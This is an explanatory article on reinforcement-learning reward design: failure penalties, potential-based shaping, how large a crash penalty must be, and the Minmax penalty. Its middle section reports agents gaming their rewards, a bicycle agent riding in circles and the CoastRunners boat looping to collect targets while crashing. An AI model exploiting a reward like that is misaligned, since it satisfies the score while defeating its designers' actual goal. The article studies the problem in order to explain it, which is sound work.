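# Penalising failure through the reward in reinforcement learning, its tuning burden, and the alternative of changing the training scenarios

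## What does it mean to defend against failure through the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being told the correct actions. The agent acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Over thousands of attempts, it gradually learns behaviour that earns a higher total. A designer who wants the agent never to crash, fall over or give a wrong answer can subtract from the reward whenever it does. This deduction is called a failure penalty. It may need only one line of code, but its effect depends on how the rewards add up over a whole attempt, and over many attempts under different conditions.

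### A lander with an unreliable engine

Our example is a simulated spacecraft that must land on the moon. The standard version of this task is *Lunar Lander*, from Gymnasium, a public library of test tasks. Song and Schneider (2022) used a harder version in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, where one of the lander's engines may lose power at a random moment, after which its throttle reaches only 60 to 100% of the normal maximum.

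At every time step the lander is in some state, which in Gymnasium's version is eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of rotation, and two that record whether each leg touches the ground. The agent then picks an action, which in the simplest version means firing the left, main or right engine, or doing nothing. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy. Here, as in most current work, the policy is a neural network that maps the state to an action, and training adjusts the network. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. It ends when the lander crashes, leaves the frame or comes to rest, or when the simulator cuts it off after 1,000 steps.

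The simulator gives a reward after each action. The lander gains points for getting closer to the pad, slowing down and staying upright, and ten more for each leg on the ground. It loses points for using fuel, at 0.3 for every frame in which the main engine fires and 0.03 for a side engine. On the last step the reward is +100 if the lander has come to rest and −100 if it has crashed or left the frame, so the standard task already penalises failure.

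What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Often the sum is discounted, which means, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Song and Schneider used γ = 0.99 for the lander. With that value, a crash penalty of 100 points 100 steps ahead counts for only about 37 points now.

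The reward measures how well the last step went, while the value function measures the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws this distinction and adds that an effective agent goes by the value of an action, not only its immediate reward. For a lander that is falling fast near the ground, firing the main engine immediately lowers the reward by 0.3 points, but it makes a landing likely instead of a crash, which raises the expected return by far more. Many training algorithms learn an estimate of the value function, called the critic, alongside the policy. A large penalty has to pass through the critic before it can change how the agent acts.

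### Scenarios and failures

Episodes can differ from one another. In one the engine works throughout, and in another it drops to 70% power halfway down. Song and Schneider call one such setting of the task a scenario and write it ψ. For a walking robot, the scenario might be the order of stairs and pits on an obstacle course. The agent does not see the whole scenario, so the lander gets no warning that its engine is about to weaken. Murphy calls the general form of such tasks a contextual Markov decision process, in which a hidden parameter, constant within an episode, determines both how the world responds and what rewards the agent receives. Both can change for the lander. An engine with a faulty fuel pump delivers less thrust and burns less fuel, so the same action has a different effect and earns a different reward.

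Song and Schneider define failure as not reaching the goal before a budget set by the user runs out. They give three examples: a walking robot that falls before it reaches its target, a wheeled robot that hits an obstacle, and a robot arm whose total reward is still below some threshold after a given time. Unlike the reward, failure is binary, and the failure rate is the share of test episodes that end in failure.

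### Two formulas with different answers

Write J(π, ψ) for the return that policy π can expect in scenario ψ, and p_train(ψ) for how often that scenario comes up in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ p_train(ψ) · J(π, ψ),

where the sum runs over all scenarios. This is the average return. Now let G(π, ψ) be 0 if the policy fails in scenario ψ and 1 if it does not, and let p_test(ψ) be how often the scenario comes up in testing. A robust policy, in Song and Schneider's formulation, is one that maximises

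Σ p_test(ψ) · G(π, ψ),

which is the same as having the lowest probability of failure.

One policy may not solve both problems, as the lander shows. Song and Schneider point out that with a healthy engine, the best plan is to fall freely until the last moment and then burn at full thrust, because that uses the least fuel. If the engine has lost power, the late burn may be too weak to keep the lander from crashing. A robust policy keeps the descent slow enough that even a weakened engine can stop the lander, but it uses more fuel on every flight.

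The following example illustrates the conflict with invented but plausible numbers and no discounting. Suppose the late burn earns 280 points with a healthy engine, and the slow descent earns 15 points less because it needs 50 more frames of main engine at full throttle. Suppose that with a weak engine the late burn always crashes, which turns the final +100 into −100, while the slow descent still lands and earns the same as before.

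| | Late burn | Slow descent |
|---|---|---|
| Return with a healthy engine | 280 | 265 |
| Return with a weak engine | 80 | 265 |
| Average return, weak engine in 5% of training episodes | 270 | 265 |
| The same, with the crash penalty raised from 100 to 300 | 260 | 265 |
| Average return, weak engine in 10% of training episodes, penalty 100 | 260 | 265 |
| Failure rate, weak engine in 5% of test episodes | 5% | 0% |

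If the engine weakens in one training episode out of twenty, the late burn has the higher average return, so a flawless training algorithm will produce a policy that burns late and crashes every time the engine weakens. This policy is the correct solution to the first formula, so the crashes don't result from a bug or too little practice. The late burn loses its advantage when the engine weakens in 7.5% of episodes, where the expected penalty for crashing (200 points times the frequency) equals the 15 points of fuel it saves.

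Measured results show the same gap between return and safety, though less starkly. Song and Schneider trained landers with nine methods, ten runs each, and tested them on 2,500 random scenarios. One method, in which an adversary disturbs the lander during training, had an average return of 272.29 and a failure rate of 4.33%. Their own method, which searches for scenarios the agent still fails and trains on those, had an average return of 272.82 and a failure rate of 0.64%. The returns are nearly equal, but landers trained with the first method failed almost seven times as often. A second adversarial method had a lower return than plain training (260.73 against 265.30) but also a lower failure rate (2.24% against 5.19%), though the spread between runs is wide enough that this reversal could be partly luck. Song and Schneider's explanation is that the large rewards from the many ordinary episodes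 outweigh the bad ones from the few that go wrong. They also found that failure rates kept improving during training after the return had nearly stopped changing.

### Two levers

In the two formulas, the designer can change only the reward in each scenario, which determines J, and the frequency of each scenario in training, p_train. How often engines weaken in real use, p_test, is a fact about the world, and the application determines what counts as a failure. Defending against failure through the reward means changing J, most directly by increasing the failure penalty. The alternative is to keep the reward the same and increase p_train for the dangerous scenarios.

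In the table, the two changes have the same effect on average return. Raising the penalty from 100 to 300 doubles the points at stake in a crash, from 200 to 400, while raising the share of weak engines from 5 to 10% doubles how often those points are at stake. Average return depends only on the product of the stake and its frequency, so either change lowers the late burn's average to 260 and makes the slow descent the better policy.

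This equivalence holds for the formula, which assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy. A real agent has to learn from the episodes it happens to get, so the two changes affect its training differently. Increasing the crash penalty doesn't change how often the agent sees a weak engine, while making weak engines twice as common gives it twice as much practice at flying with one.

Penalising failure through the reward also assumes that the goal can be expressed as a reward. Murphy cites the reward hypothesis, a conjecture that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, and notes that its truth depends on what one means by a goal. "Never crash" fits the hypothesis awkwardly, because an agent maximising an expected sum will always accept some small chance of a crash if it saves enough fuel. Even with a penalty of 300 points, the late burn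 again has the higher expected reward once weak engines make up less than 3.75% of training. Whether a penalty effectively prohibits failure depends on the size of the other numbers in the reward and on how often the danger arises.

### The claim, and where it comes from

Song and Schneider chose to change the training scenarios and dismissed changing the reward in one sentence. They write that giving a high penalty for failure is possible but "often requires expert supervision and fine-tuning for the training to be stable". Many practitioners would probably agree, but the paper cites no source for this claim and doesn't test it experimentally. It also doesn't define "stable", which could mean that learning curves don't swing up and down, that runs from different random starts turn out similarly, or that training doesn't collapse altogether.

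Two years later, Song (2024) repeated the sentence almost word for word in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Curricular Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, again without a citation or a test. The thesis adds that the experiments used the default reward functions of the benchmark tasks. Song and Schneider tuned settings of the adversarial methods, and one of their own, but not the reward. Their comparisons therefore concern what happens when the training conditions change while the penalty stays the same.

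The lander's default reward includes a 100-point crash penalty, so plain training, with its 5.19% failure rate, is already an example of penalising failure. The size of that penalty was chosen for a general-purpose test task in which engines do not break. With the same penalty in place, the new training scenarios cut failures to 0.64%. A penalty of 300 or 1,000 points might have closed part of the gap, or it might have wrecked the training, as predicted in the sentence. These experiments don't show which, because none of them used a larger penalty.

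So the claim needs evidence from elsewhere. It has three parts: a high penalty can destabilise training, careful tuning fixes this, and the tuning takes an expert. Some of these could be true and others false. For instance, a simple automatic procedure might fix the instability, in which case no expert is needed. The word "often" adds a claim about how common the problem is. One paper's experience could not establish that, and this paper reports none.

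### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Song and Schneider call adding a high failure penalty "reward shaping", though the term is ambiguous. Reward shaping exists because agents struggle to learn from a reward for success alone. A designer could make average return equal the success rate by giving 1 point for success and 0 for failure, dropping the discount, and training on the test scenarios. But an untrained lander crashes nearly every time, so nearly every episode would score 0 and the agent would have almost no way to learn which of its attempts was the least bad. Designers therefore add rewards along the way, such as points for approaching the pad.

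In the loose sense, reward shaping means adding any such term, whatever its effect on the agent's eventual behaviour, so a failure penalty qualifies. In the strict sense, it includes only terms that leave the best policy unchanged, though they can speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the terms with this property are those built from differences of a function of the state, and using them is called potential-based shaping.

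The lander's program contains both sorts of term. In *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of an earlier release, credited to Oleg Klimov, a variable named "shaping" holds a score for the current state based on distance, speed, tilt and leg contact. The code first sets the reward to the change in that score since the previous step. A leg that touches down earns ten points and loses them if it lifts off again, so the agent cannot collect them repeatedly by bouncing. This is modelled on shaping in the strict sense. Outside that variable, the code deducts fuel costs and sets the reward to −100 for a crash. *MO-Lunar-Lander-Continuous*, a variant from MO-Gymnasium, keeps the same division but reports the reward as four numbers: one for crash or landing, one for shaping, and one each for main-engine and side-engine fuel.

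The distinction matters for the claim because a failure penalty is meant to change which policy is best. In the table, the penalty makes the slow descent rank above the late burn. Strict shaping could help the lander learn either manoeuvre faster, but it could never change which one ranks higher.

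## Which changes to the reward alter what the agent prefers?

Strict shaping can't move the slow descent ahead of the late burn because it changes the return of both by the same amount. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For the lander, the potential might be high near the pad and low far from it. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to the next state s′, the reward for that step grows by

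γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a state with a clearly higher potential earns points, and moving to a lower one generally costs points. The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that such terms leave the best policy unchanged, holds for any potentials the designer picks.

### Why the extra points cancel

In an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted shaping terms add up to

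[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives +γΦ(s₁) from one step and −γΦ(s₁) from the next, so s₁ drops out of the sum. The same happens to every other state between the start and the end. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term depends on where the episode ends, and it must vanish for the theorem to hold. In a task that never ends, it vanishes because γᴺ shrinks towards 0 while the potentials stay bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0.

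In this example, the potentials are invented and γ = 0.9. Two flights both start in a state with potential 10. One approaches the pad through states with potentials 20 and 30 and then lands. The other drifts away to a state with potential 5 and then crashes. The landed and crashed states both have potential 0.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing (10 → 20 → 30 → 0) | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7 | 0 − 30 = −30 | 8 + 0.9 × 7 − 0.81 × 30 = −10 |
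| Crash (10 → 5 → 0) | 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5 | 0 − 5 = −5 | | −5.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −10 |

Both flights lose 10 points, the potential of the starting state. The flight that lands gains points on the approach and loses them again at touchdown. Because the total is the same on every path, a policy that lands nine times in ten and one that always crashes both lose 10 points on average. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same.

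### The state in which an episode ends

Grześ (2017) argues in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the original analysis did not consider the potential of goal states. In his counterexample, an agent can step into either of two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The agent's current state has a potential of 0, so shaping makes the two steps worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent therefore prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, stepping into that goal is worth 990, compared with 109.9 for the other.

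Setting the potential of every final state to 0 removes the problem. This includes the state an episode has reached when the simulator stops it at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

This condition separates shaping from penalising failure. Suppose a designer gives the crashed state a potential of −1,000 and the landed state a potential of 0. Every crash then adds −1,000γᴺ to the return and no landing does, so the designer has added a failure penalty, even though the formula looks like potential-based shaping.

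By the same test, the standard lander's points for approaching the pad are not quite strict shaping. On the last step the code replaces the shaping reward with +100 or −100, so it never subtracts the points the lander gained on the way down. The code also leaves out the γ, so the cancellation is slightly off at every step if training uses discounting. This probably does little harm, because the leftover points favour ending the flight slow, upright and near the pad.

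### What this means for avoiding failure

With a weak engine in 5% of training episodes, the late burn scored 270 points and the slow descent 265. If the starting state has a potential of 50, strict shaping lowers both scores by 50, to 220 and 215, so the agent still prefers the late burn. A higher crash penalty can reverse the preference because it lowers the scores only of policies that fail. The size of the penalty needed depends on the other rewards.

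A penalty doesn't always change which policy is best. When the engine weakens in 10% of episodes, the slow descent is already the better policy, and a higher crash penalty only increases its advantage. This is compatible with the other half of the 1999 theorem. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the claim is that only the potential-based form preserves the optimal policies in every possible environment. Other changes may also be harmless in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

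Strict shaping can still help an agent that already has a reason to avoid crashing. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed why for algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep a table of the estimated return for each action in each state. An agent that starts with zeros in its table and receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with Φ(s) and receives no shaping. The potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is, which experience then corrects.

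A designer could give a low potential to states in which the lander is falling fast near the ground. The agent would lose points on entering such a state, several steps before the crash, and might learn to brake after fewer crashes. Bahrpeyma cites a 2003 analysis by Laud and DeJong that describes the benefit of shaping as a shorter wait between an action and the first informative reward. If the reward favours a late burn despite the occasional crash, though, the agent may just learn that burn sooner.

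### Agents that went round in circles

Before the theorem, designers often added rewards for progress without checking whether they cancelled. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly.

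An agent can earn reward by circling if it gains points for getting closer to the goal but loses none for moving away. Suppose it earns 1 point for every metre of progress and loses nothing when it rides back. Circling 10 metres closer and then 10 metres further away earns it 10 points per lap for as long as the bicycle stays upright. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that, to prevent this in the undiscounted case, the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the agent loses 10 points on the ride back and earns nothing for the lap. With discounting, single steps around a loop can still earn points, as Bahrpeyma notes, but the agent cannot raise its total return by looping.

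The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) also went in circles, but for a slightly different reason. CoastRunners, the racing game the agent played, gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for moving round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in a wide circle, timed to hit each one as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

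*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. This explains why the boat circled, but it wrongly suggests that a potential-based reward would have fixed the problem. Potential-based shaping preserves an objective that is already in the reward, and the boat's reward was the game's own score, which contained no such objective. If the points for targets had cancelled out over each loop, the agent would have had no reason to go anywhere. It needed a reward for finishing the race, which a penalty for crashing wouldn't have supplied. Such a penalty might only have taught the boat to circle without crashing.

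### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares policies by the return they earn, and it doesn't describe the training that is supposed to find them. Bahrpeyma's review, which compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or other guidance during training, pays close attention to this gap. The designer might, for instance, want to base the potential on the critic's latest estimates. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if each step uses the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives at the next:

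γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

This formula preserves the optimal policies if the potential meets certain conditions on the information it depends on, but it doesn't ensure that training stays stable or that the guidance stays useful. When the reward changes over time, the values the critic is learning to estimate change too, and Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner as unresolved. Guidance that helps early in training may also become less informative as the policy changes.

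Even the cancellation breaks easily in practice. Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the program updates the potential of the arrival state in a stored step but keeps the old value for the departure state, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the cancellation for the moment, but the agent faces a new learning problem each time the potential changes.

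Changes that make no difference in theory can also affect what a neural network learns. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to every potential made shaping more effective, although in the idealised theory this shifts all returns equally. One possible explanation, based on the equivalence between shaping and starting values, is that the constant changes how the network's initial estimates compare with the rewards it later receives.

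### Training against an uncertain reward

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) use the same invariance for a different purpose in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a designer who is unsure of the right reward and can only name a range of plausible ones. In this kind of robust training, an adversary picks the reward in that range under which the agent does worst, and the agent learns to do as well as possible against it. Many rewards in the range differ only by a potential-based term, so policies rank the same under each of them. The adversary wastes updates when it moves between these rewards, because the agent's task gets no harder.

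The simplest case has one state and two actions that lead to the same next state. If each action may earn anything from 0 to 1, the possible rewards fill a square, but only the difference between the two affects the agent's choice. Liu and colleagues therefore let one reward stand for each group of equivalent ones, and they prove that this leaves the best achievable worst-case return unchanged. In larger tasks, a neural network learns a potential, and the algorithm subtracts the corresponding shaping term from the reward before updating the policy. Their proof that the practical algorithm converges relies on an assumption that does not directly apply to neural networks.

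The method reached a substantially higher worst-case return than standard robust training in a small grid world, where the adversary could search the merged range directly. Liu and colleagues then tested it on five simulated movement tasks, two Atari games and a robot hand that manipulates a pen. They compared it with two robust versions of PPO, a common training algorithm: one that favours varied actions and one that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Over five runs per task, the method had a higher mean return in all 16 comparisons, by 9.2% to 107.7%. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, where the return rose from 1,583 to 3,288. The reported average gains are 17.6% over one baseline and 39.0% over the other, but they are calculated from averages of raw returns, so tasks that score in the thousands dominate them. The confidence intervals overlap in several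 comparisons, including both on the Atari game Pong.

A further test on Walker2d, a simulated walker, shows more directly that equivalent rewards can produce different training results. Liu and colleagues disturbed the reward during training so that walking backwards could also be rewarded, then measured the return under the original reward. With the learned shaping term removed, the walker scored −188. They added the term back in quarters, and the score fell to −197, −207, −252 and finally −260, the result for ordinary robust training. In theory, adding back any share of this term leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Subtracting a randomly chosen shaping term instead gave −226, with a wide spread between runs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on which term the algorithm removes.

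The best of these scores is still far below the 2,862 that ordinary robust training reached on the same task without the disturbance, so the method recovered only part of the lost return. The experiments also measure return, not how often the walker fails. Merging equivalent rewards would not resolve a designer's uncertainty about how large the crash penalty should be, because two penalties that rank the late burn and the slow descent differently are not equivalent, and the adversary could still choose between them.

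## How large must a failure penalty be?

A designer can work out how large a failure penalty must be from the other rewards and the risk of failure that is acceptable. Suppose a self-driving car gets 10 points for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −P for a crash. If a fraction q of its trips end in a crash, driving earns an average of

10(1 − q) − Pq

points per trip. Driving is better than parking when this average is above 0, which happens when q is below 10/(10 + P).

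With P = 100, a crash loses ten times as many points as a trip earns. The limit is then 10/110, so the reward still favours driving as long as the car crashes less than once in 11 trips. A designer who will accept at most one crash in 100,000 trips needs a penalty of 999,990 points. The last column of this table converts the risk into a distance, assuming that every trip is 10 km long and every crash happens halfway.

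| Crash penalty | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie | Distance driven per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 trips | 15 km |
| 100 | 1 in 11 trips | 105 km |
| 1,000 | 1 in 101 trips | 1,005 km |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,001 trips | about 1,000,000 km |

Making the car ten times safer requires a penalty roughly ten times larger. Multiplying all the rewards by the same number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the designer could instead leave the penalty at 100 and reduce the reward for a trip to 0.001 points.

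### The indifference point

The crash probability at which driving and parking tie is the indifference point of the reward function. If G stands for the return of each outcome, and parking ranks below a completed trip, the indifference point is

q* = (G_trip − G_parked) / (G_trip − G_crash).

G_crash is the return of the whole drive up to and including the crash, so it counts any reward earned before the crash as well as the penalty. Many driving rewards give points for progress along the way. If the car has earned 5 of its 10 points when it crashes halfway, and the penalty is 4, G_crash is +1, which is more than the car would get by parking. The formula then gives 10/9, which is higher than any probability can be, so even a car that crashed on every trip would earn more by driving than by staying parked.

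A penalty for standing still also makes the car accept more risk. If the car loses 5 points for parking and 100 for a crash, the crash probability at which it is indifferent between driving and parking rises from 10/110 to 15/110, or about one crash in seven trips. A designer who adds this penalty to get the car moving therefore weakens the deterrent effect of the crash penalty, even if its value stays at 100.

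Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this calculation into a test for reward functions. The test is based on an axiom of utility theory, which states that if someone prefers C to B and B to A, they value some gamble between A and C exactly as much as getting B for certain. In the test, B is an outcome the agent can reach safely, often by doing nothing, while C and A are the good and bad results of taking a risk. The designer works out which gamble the reward function rates as equal to B and compares its risk with the risk that people accept. The test needs no training, and it also works outside driving. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the agent can finish a level with one action or stay to collect more points and perhaps run out of time.

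### What published driving rewards would accept

Knox and colleagues applied the test to research on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and arbitrarily picked 10 to study closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. They got the missing details for the other nine by writing to those papers' authors. They could then calculate the undiscounted return of a given drive for nine of the 10 papers.

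The first comparison was simpler than finding the indifference point. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, while another stays safely parked. Presumably everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher return. Under those seven, parking is never the better choice, however high the crash rate.

The other two got the order right, so the indifference point shows how much risk they allow. Knox and colleagues converted it to kilometres per collision, as in the table above, and compared it with police-reported US collisions. As a rough lower limit on the safety that society tolerates, they used drunk drivers aged 16 or 17, who are breaking the law. They estimated this group's crash rate by multiplying the rate for all drivers of that age by 37, a published figure for the added risk at a blood alcohol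 level of 0.08 or more. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk drivers would have been acceptable.

The human figures are rough, partly because police reports miss many minor collisions, but that could hardly explain a factor of 2,000. Knox and colleagues add that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to one of the nine papers, which presented its task as a racing video game. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe early research rather than the cars now on the road.

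The test also doesn't measure how often the trained cars crashed. Even a lenient reward function ranks a completed trip above a crash, so an agent that can drive without crashing still has a reason to do so. The leniency matters when driving safely means giving up something, such as time or progress, or when the car isn't yet good enough to drive safely. In those cases, the reward function favours risks that the agent shouldn't take.

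Other terms in these rewards made the effect of the crash penalty harder to judge. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping in the loose sense, rewarding the car for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. The papers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the real objective or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

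Knox and colleagues accept trading safety against other things that people actually care about. Fuel is a real cost, and a car that saves fuel might brake or accelerate a little less readily. They argue that if the designer weights fuel and collisions correctly, the fuel cost should barely affect how often the car crashes. The designers of these rewards had mostly tuned the weights by trial and error, without working out what crash rate those weights implied.

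### Would a stricter penalty stop the car from driving?

A designer might defend the lenient penalties as necessary for learning. An untrained car crashes often, so under a strict penalty it would correctly learn that staying parked earns more reward than driving. It would then get no more practice and never become safe enough to drive.

The trip example shows how this could happen. With a penalty of 100, a beginner that crashes on one trip in five averages −12 points per trip, so it does better to park. Driving is better than parking for this beginner only if the penalty is below 40. Once the car crashes on only one trip in 1,000, driving is better with any penalty below 9,990.

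Knox and colleagues accept that the car can get stuck, but they don't think the reward should be permanently lenient to prevent this. The penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car drives, so it would have to rise as the car improves. In their view, the real reward function defines the task and shouldn't change with the car's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or using reward shaping that the designer states openly and keeps separate from the real reward.

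In one version of the shaping, the designer would first set the real crash penalty to reflect the risk people accept, then start training with a much smaller penalty and gradually raise it to the real one. Because the final stage uses the real reward, the smaller penalties earlier in training don't change which policy is best in the end. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and it depends on the car improving fast enough. In the trip example, a car facing the full penalty of a million points must crash less than once in 100,000 trips for driving to score better than staying parked. If it never gets that good, it will end up parked, which is what a designer who set the penalty to match the acceptable risk should want.

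### The penalty that minimises failure

Parking is only one of the car's alternatives. A reward could rank driving and parking correctly and still favour fast driving over slow driving when it shouldn't. The same calculation works for any two policies. Suppose the riskier one earns g more points, leaving failures aside, and its probability of failing is higher by d. The safer policy has the higher average return if a failure costs more than

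g/d.

For the lander with the unreliable engine, burning late saves fuel worth 15 points but causes a crash in an extra 5% of episodes. To make the late burn score worse on average, a crash must reduce the total reward by more than 15/0.05 = 300 points. A lander that crashes already misses the 100-point reward for landing, so the penalty itself must exceed 200 points.

A designer may want the lowest possible failure rate, even if that means giving up other rewards. The loss from failing must then exceed g/d for every policy riskier than the safest one. *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of the Witwatersrand, calls the smallest penalty that achieves this the Minmax penalty. It has to work for every task in a given environment whose rewards lie between a minimum R_MIN and a maximum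 R_MAX. The theory covers undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends in either a safe goal or an unsafe state.

Nangue Tasse estimates the penalty from two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest number of steps, on average, that any policy takes to end the episode, starting from the worst state. The controllability C describes how well the agent can steer towards a safe ending. In the thesis it is the smallest probability of ending safely, over all states and policies, leaving out cases where the probability is zero. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be lower than

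(R_MIN − R_MAX) · D / C.

A 2023 version of the theory used the lower of this number and R_MIN. The formula has the same structure as g/d. The most a policy could gain by taking a risk is roughly the gap between the highest and lowest reward times the number of steps, and C is meant to account for how much the agent's choices affect its safety.

The thesis illustrates the formula with a small environment called the chain-walk. From the starting state, one action leads to an unsafe state, where the episode ends. The other leads to a middle state and from there to the goal. Every step gives a reward of −1, so the total reward for the safe route is −2. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent goes there because that ends the episode sooner. It takes the safe route once the reward for entering the unsafe state is less than −2. The formula gives the same threshold, because R_MIN is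 −1, R_MAX is 0, D is 2 and C is 1.

Nangue Tasse then adds two random effects. With probability p₁ the first action has the opposite effect, and with probability p₂ the agent gets stuck in the middle state for another step. If both probabilities are 0.4, the agent spends an average of 1.67 steps in the middle state, and the threshold is about −2.67. The formula gives −5, which is safe but almost twice as harsh as necessary. The overshoot is far larger if the first action goes wrong 1% of the time and the agent never gets stuck. The threshold is then still −2, but C drops to 0.01 and the formula gives −199.

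A penalty larger than necessary can slow the calculation of the best policy. In the chain-walk, where a computer can calculate this policy from the known probabilities, Nangue Tasse found that the calculation took longer with a penalty of 10 points. A penalty of 0 produced an unsafe policy.

### Does the theorem hold?

According to the 2023 version of the theorem, if the reward for failing is below the threshold, the best policy minimises the probability of failure for all task rewards in the range, and if it is above the threshold, the best policy is unsafe for all of them.

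A single choice between two exits shows that the claim about rewards above the threshold is too strong. Suppose task rewards can lie anywhere between −1 and 0, the safe exit gives a reward of 0, and the unsafe exit gives −0.5. Both D and C equal 1, so the threshold is −1. The agent chooses the safe exit because its reward is higher, but the theorem implies that it will choose the unsafe one because −0.5 is above the threshold. The penalty would be too small only for some other tasks, such as one where the safe exit gives −1.

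The thesis corrects this by claiming only that the best policy is unsafe for at least one task reward, and it no longer treats the formula as the exact threshold. *ROSARL*, a workshop poster by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), summarises the revised result, which places the Minmax penalty between a lower and an upper bound. The formula with C gives the lower bound, which should always be harsh enough.

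However, the thesis's definition of C seems to break this guarantee. Consider another choice between two actions, with task rewards again between −1 and 0:

- Action A ends safely 50% of the time and then pays 0.
- Action B ends safely 51% of the time and then pays −1.

D is 1 and C is 0.5, so the formula gives −2. If the reward for failure is −3, which is lower than the formula requires, the agent still chooses A, because A's average reward is −1.5 and B's is −1.98. The agent would choose B, which is slightly safer, only if the reward for failure were below −51.

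C measures how likely the agent is to end safely, but the g/d calculation depends on how much safer one policy is than another, which here is only one percentage point. The thesis's proof appears to go wrong where it substitutes the whole penalty for the penalty multiplied by the probability of failing. This lowers the larger side of an inequality, so the inequality may no longer hold.

If the range of task rewards includes 0, the guarantee would hold with a smaller C, namely the smallest non-zero difference in failure probability between any two policies. The 2023 proof requires C to be no larger than the difference in failure probability between the policies it compares. For actions A and B, this C is 0.01 and the formula gives −100, which is below the required −51.

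With this correction, the guaranteed penalty can be enormous, and in some tasks no finite penalty is large enough. Suppose a car can choose any speed v between 0 and 1, earns v points and crashes with probability v². With a crash penalty of P, its average return is v − Pv², which is highest at v = 1/(2P). This speed is above zero however large P is, so the car never chooses the safest policy, which is to stand still. A large penalty does make crashes very rare in this example, because the crash probability at the best speed is 1/(4P²), or one in 40,000 for a penalty of 100.

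### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

Even where the threshold exists, it is hard to calculate. Nangue Tasse argues that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large environment, because the bounds depend on the diameter and finding the diameter requires solving a longest-path problem. This argument is about computing the bounds, though, and the penalty between them might be easier to find. In any case, a robot usually doesn't know the probabilities the calculation needs.

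The thesis therefore proposes a simple rule based on the critic's value estimates. During training, the program records the lowest and highest values the critic has produced so far and the lowest and highest rewards the agent has received. The penalty is the lowest of these four numbers minus the highest. If they range from −5 to 20, for example, the reward for failing becomes −25. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the program replaces the reward with the current penalty and updates the policy and the critic as usual.

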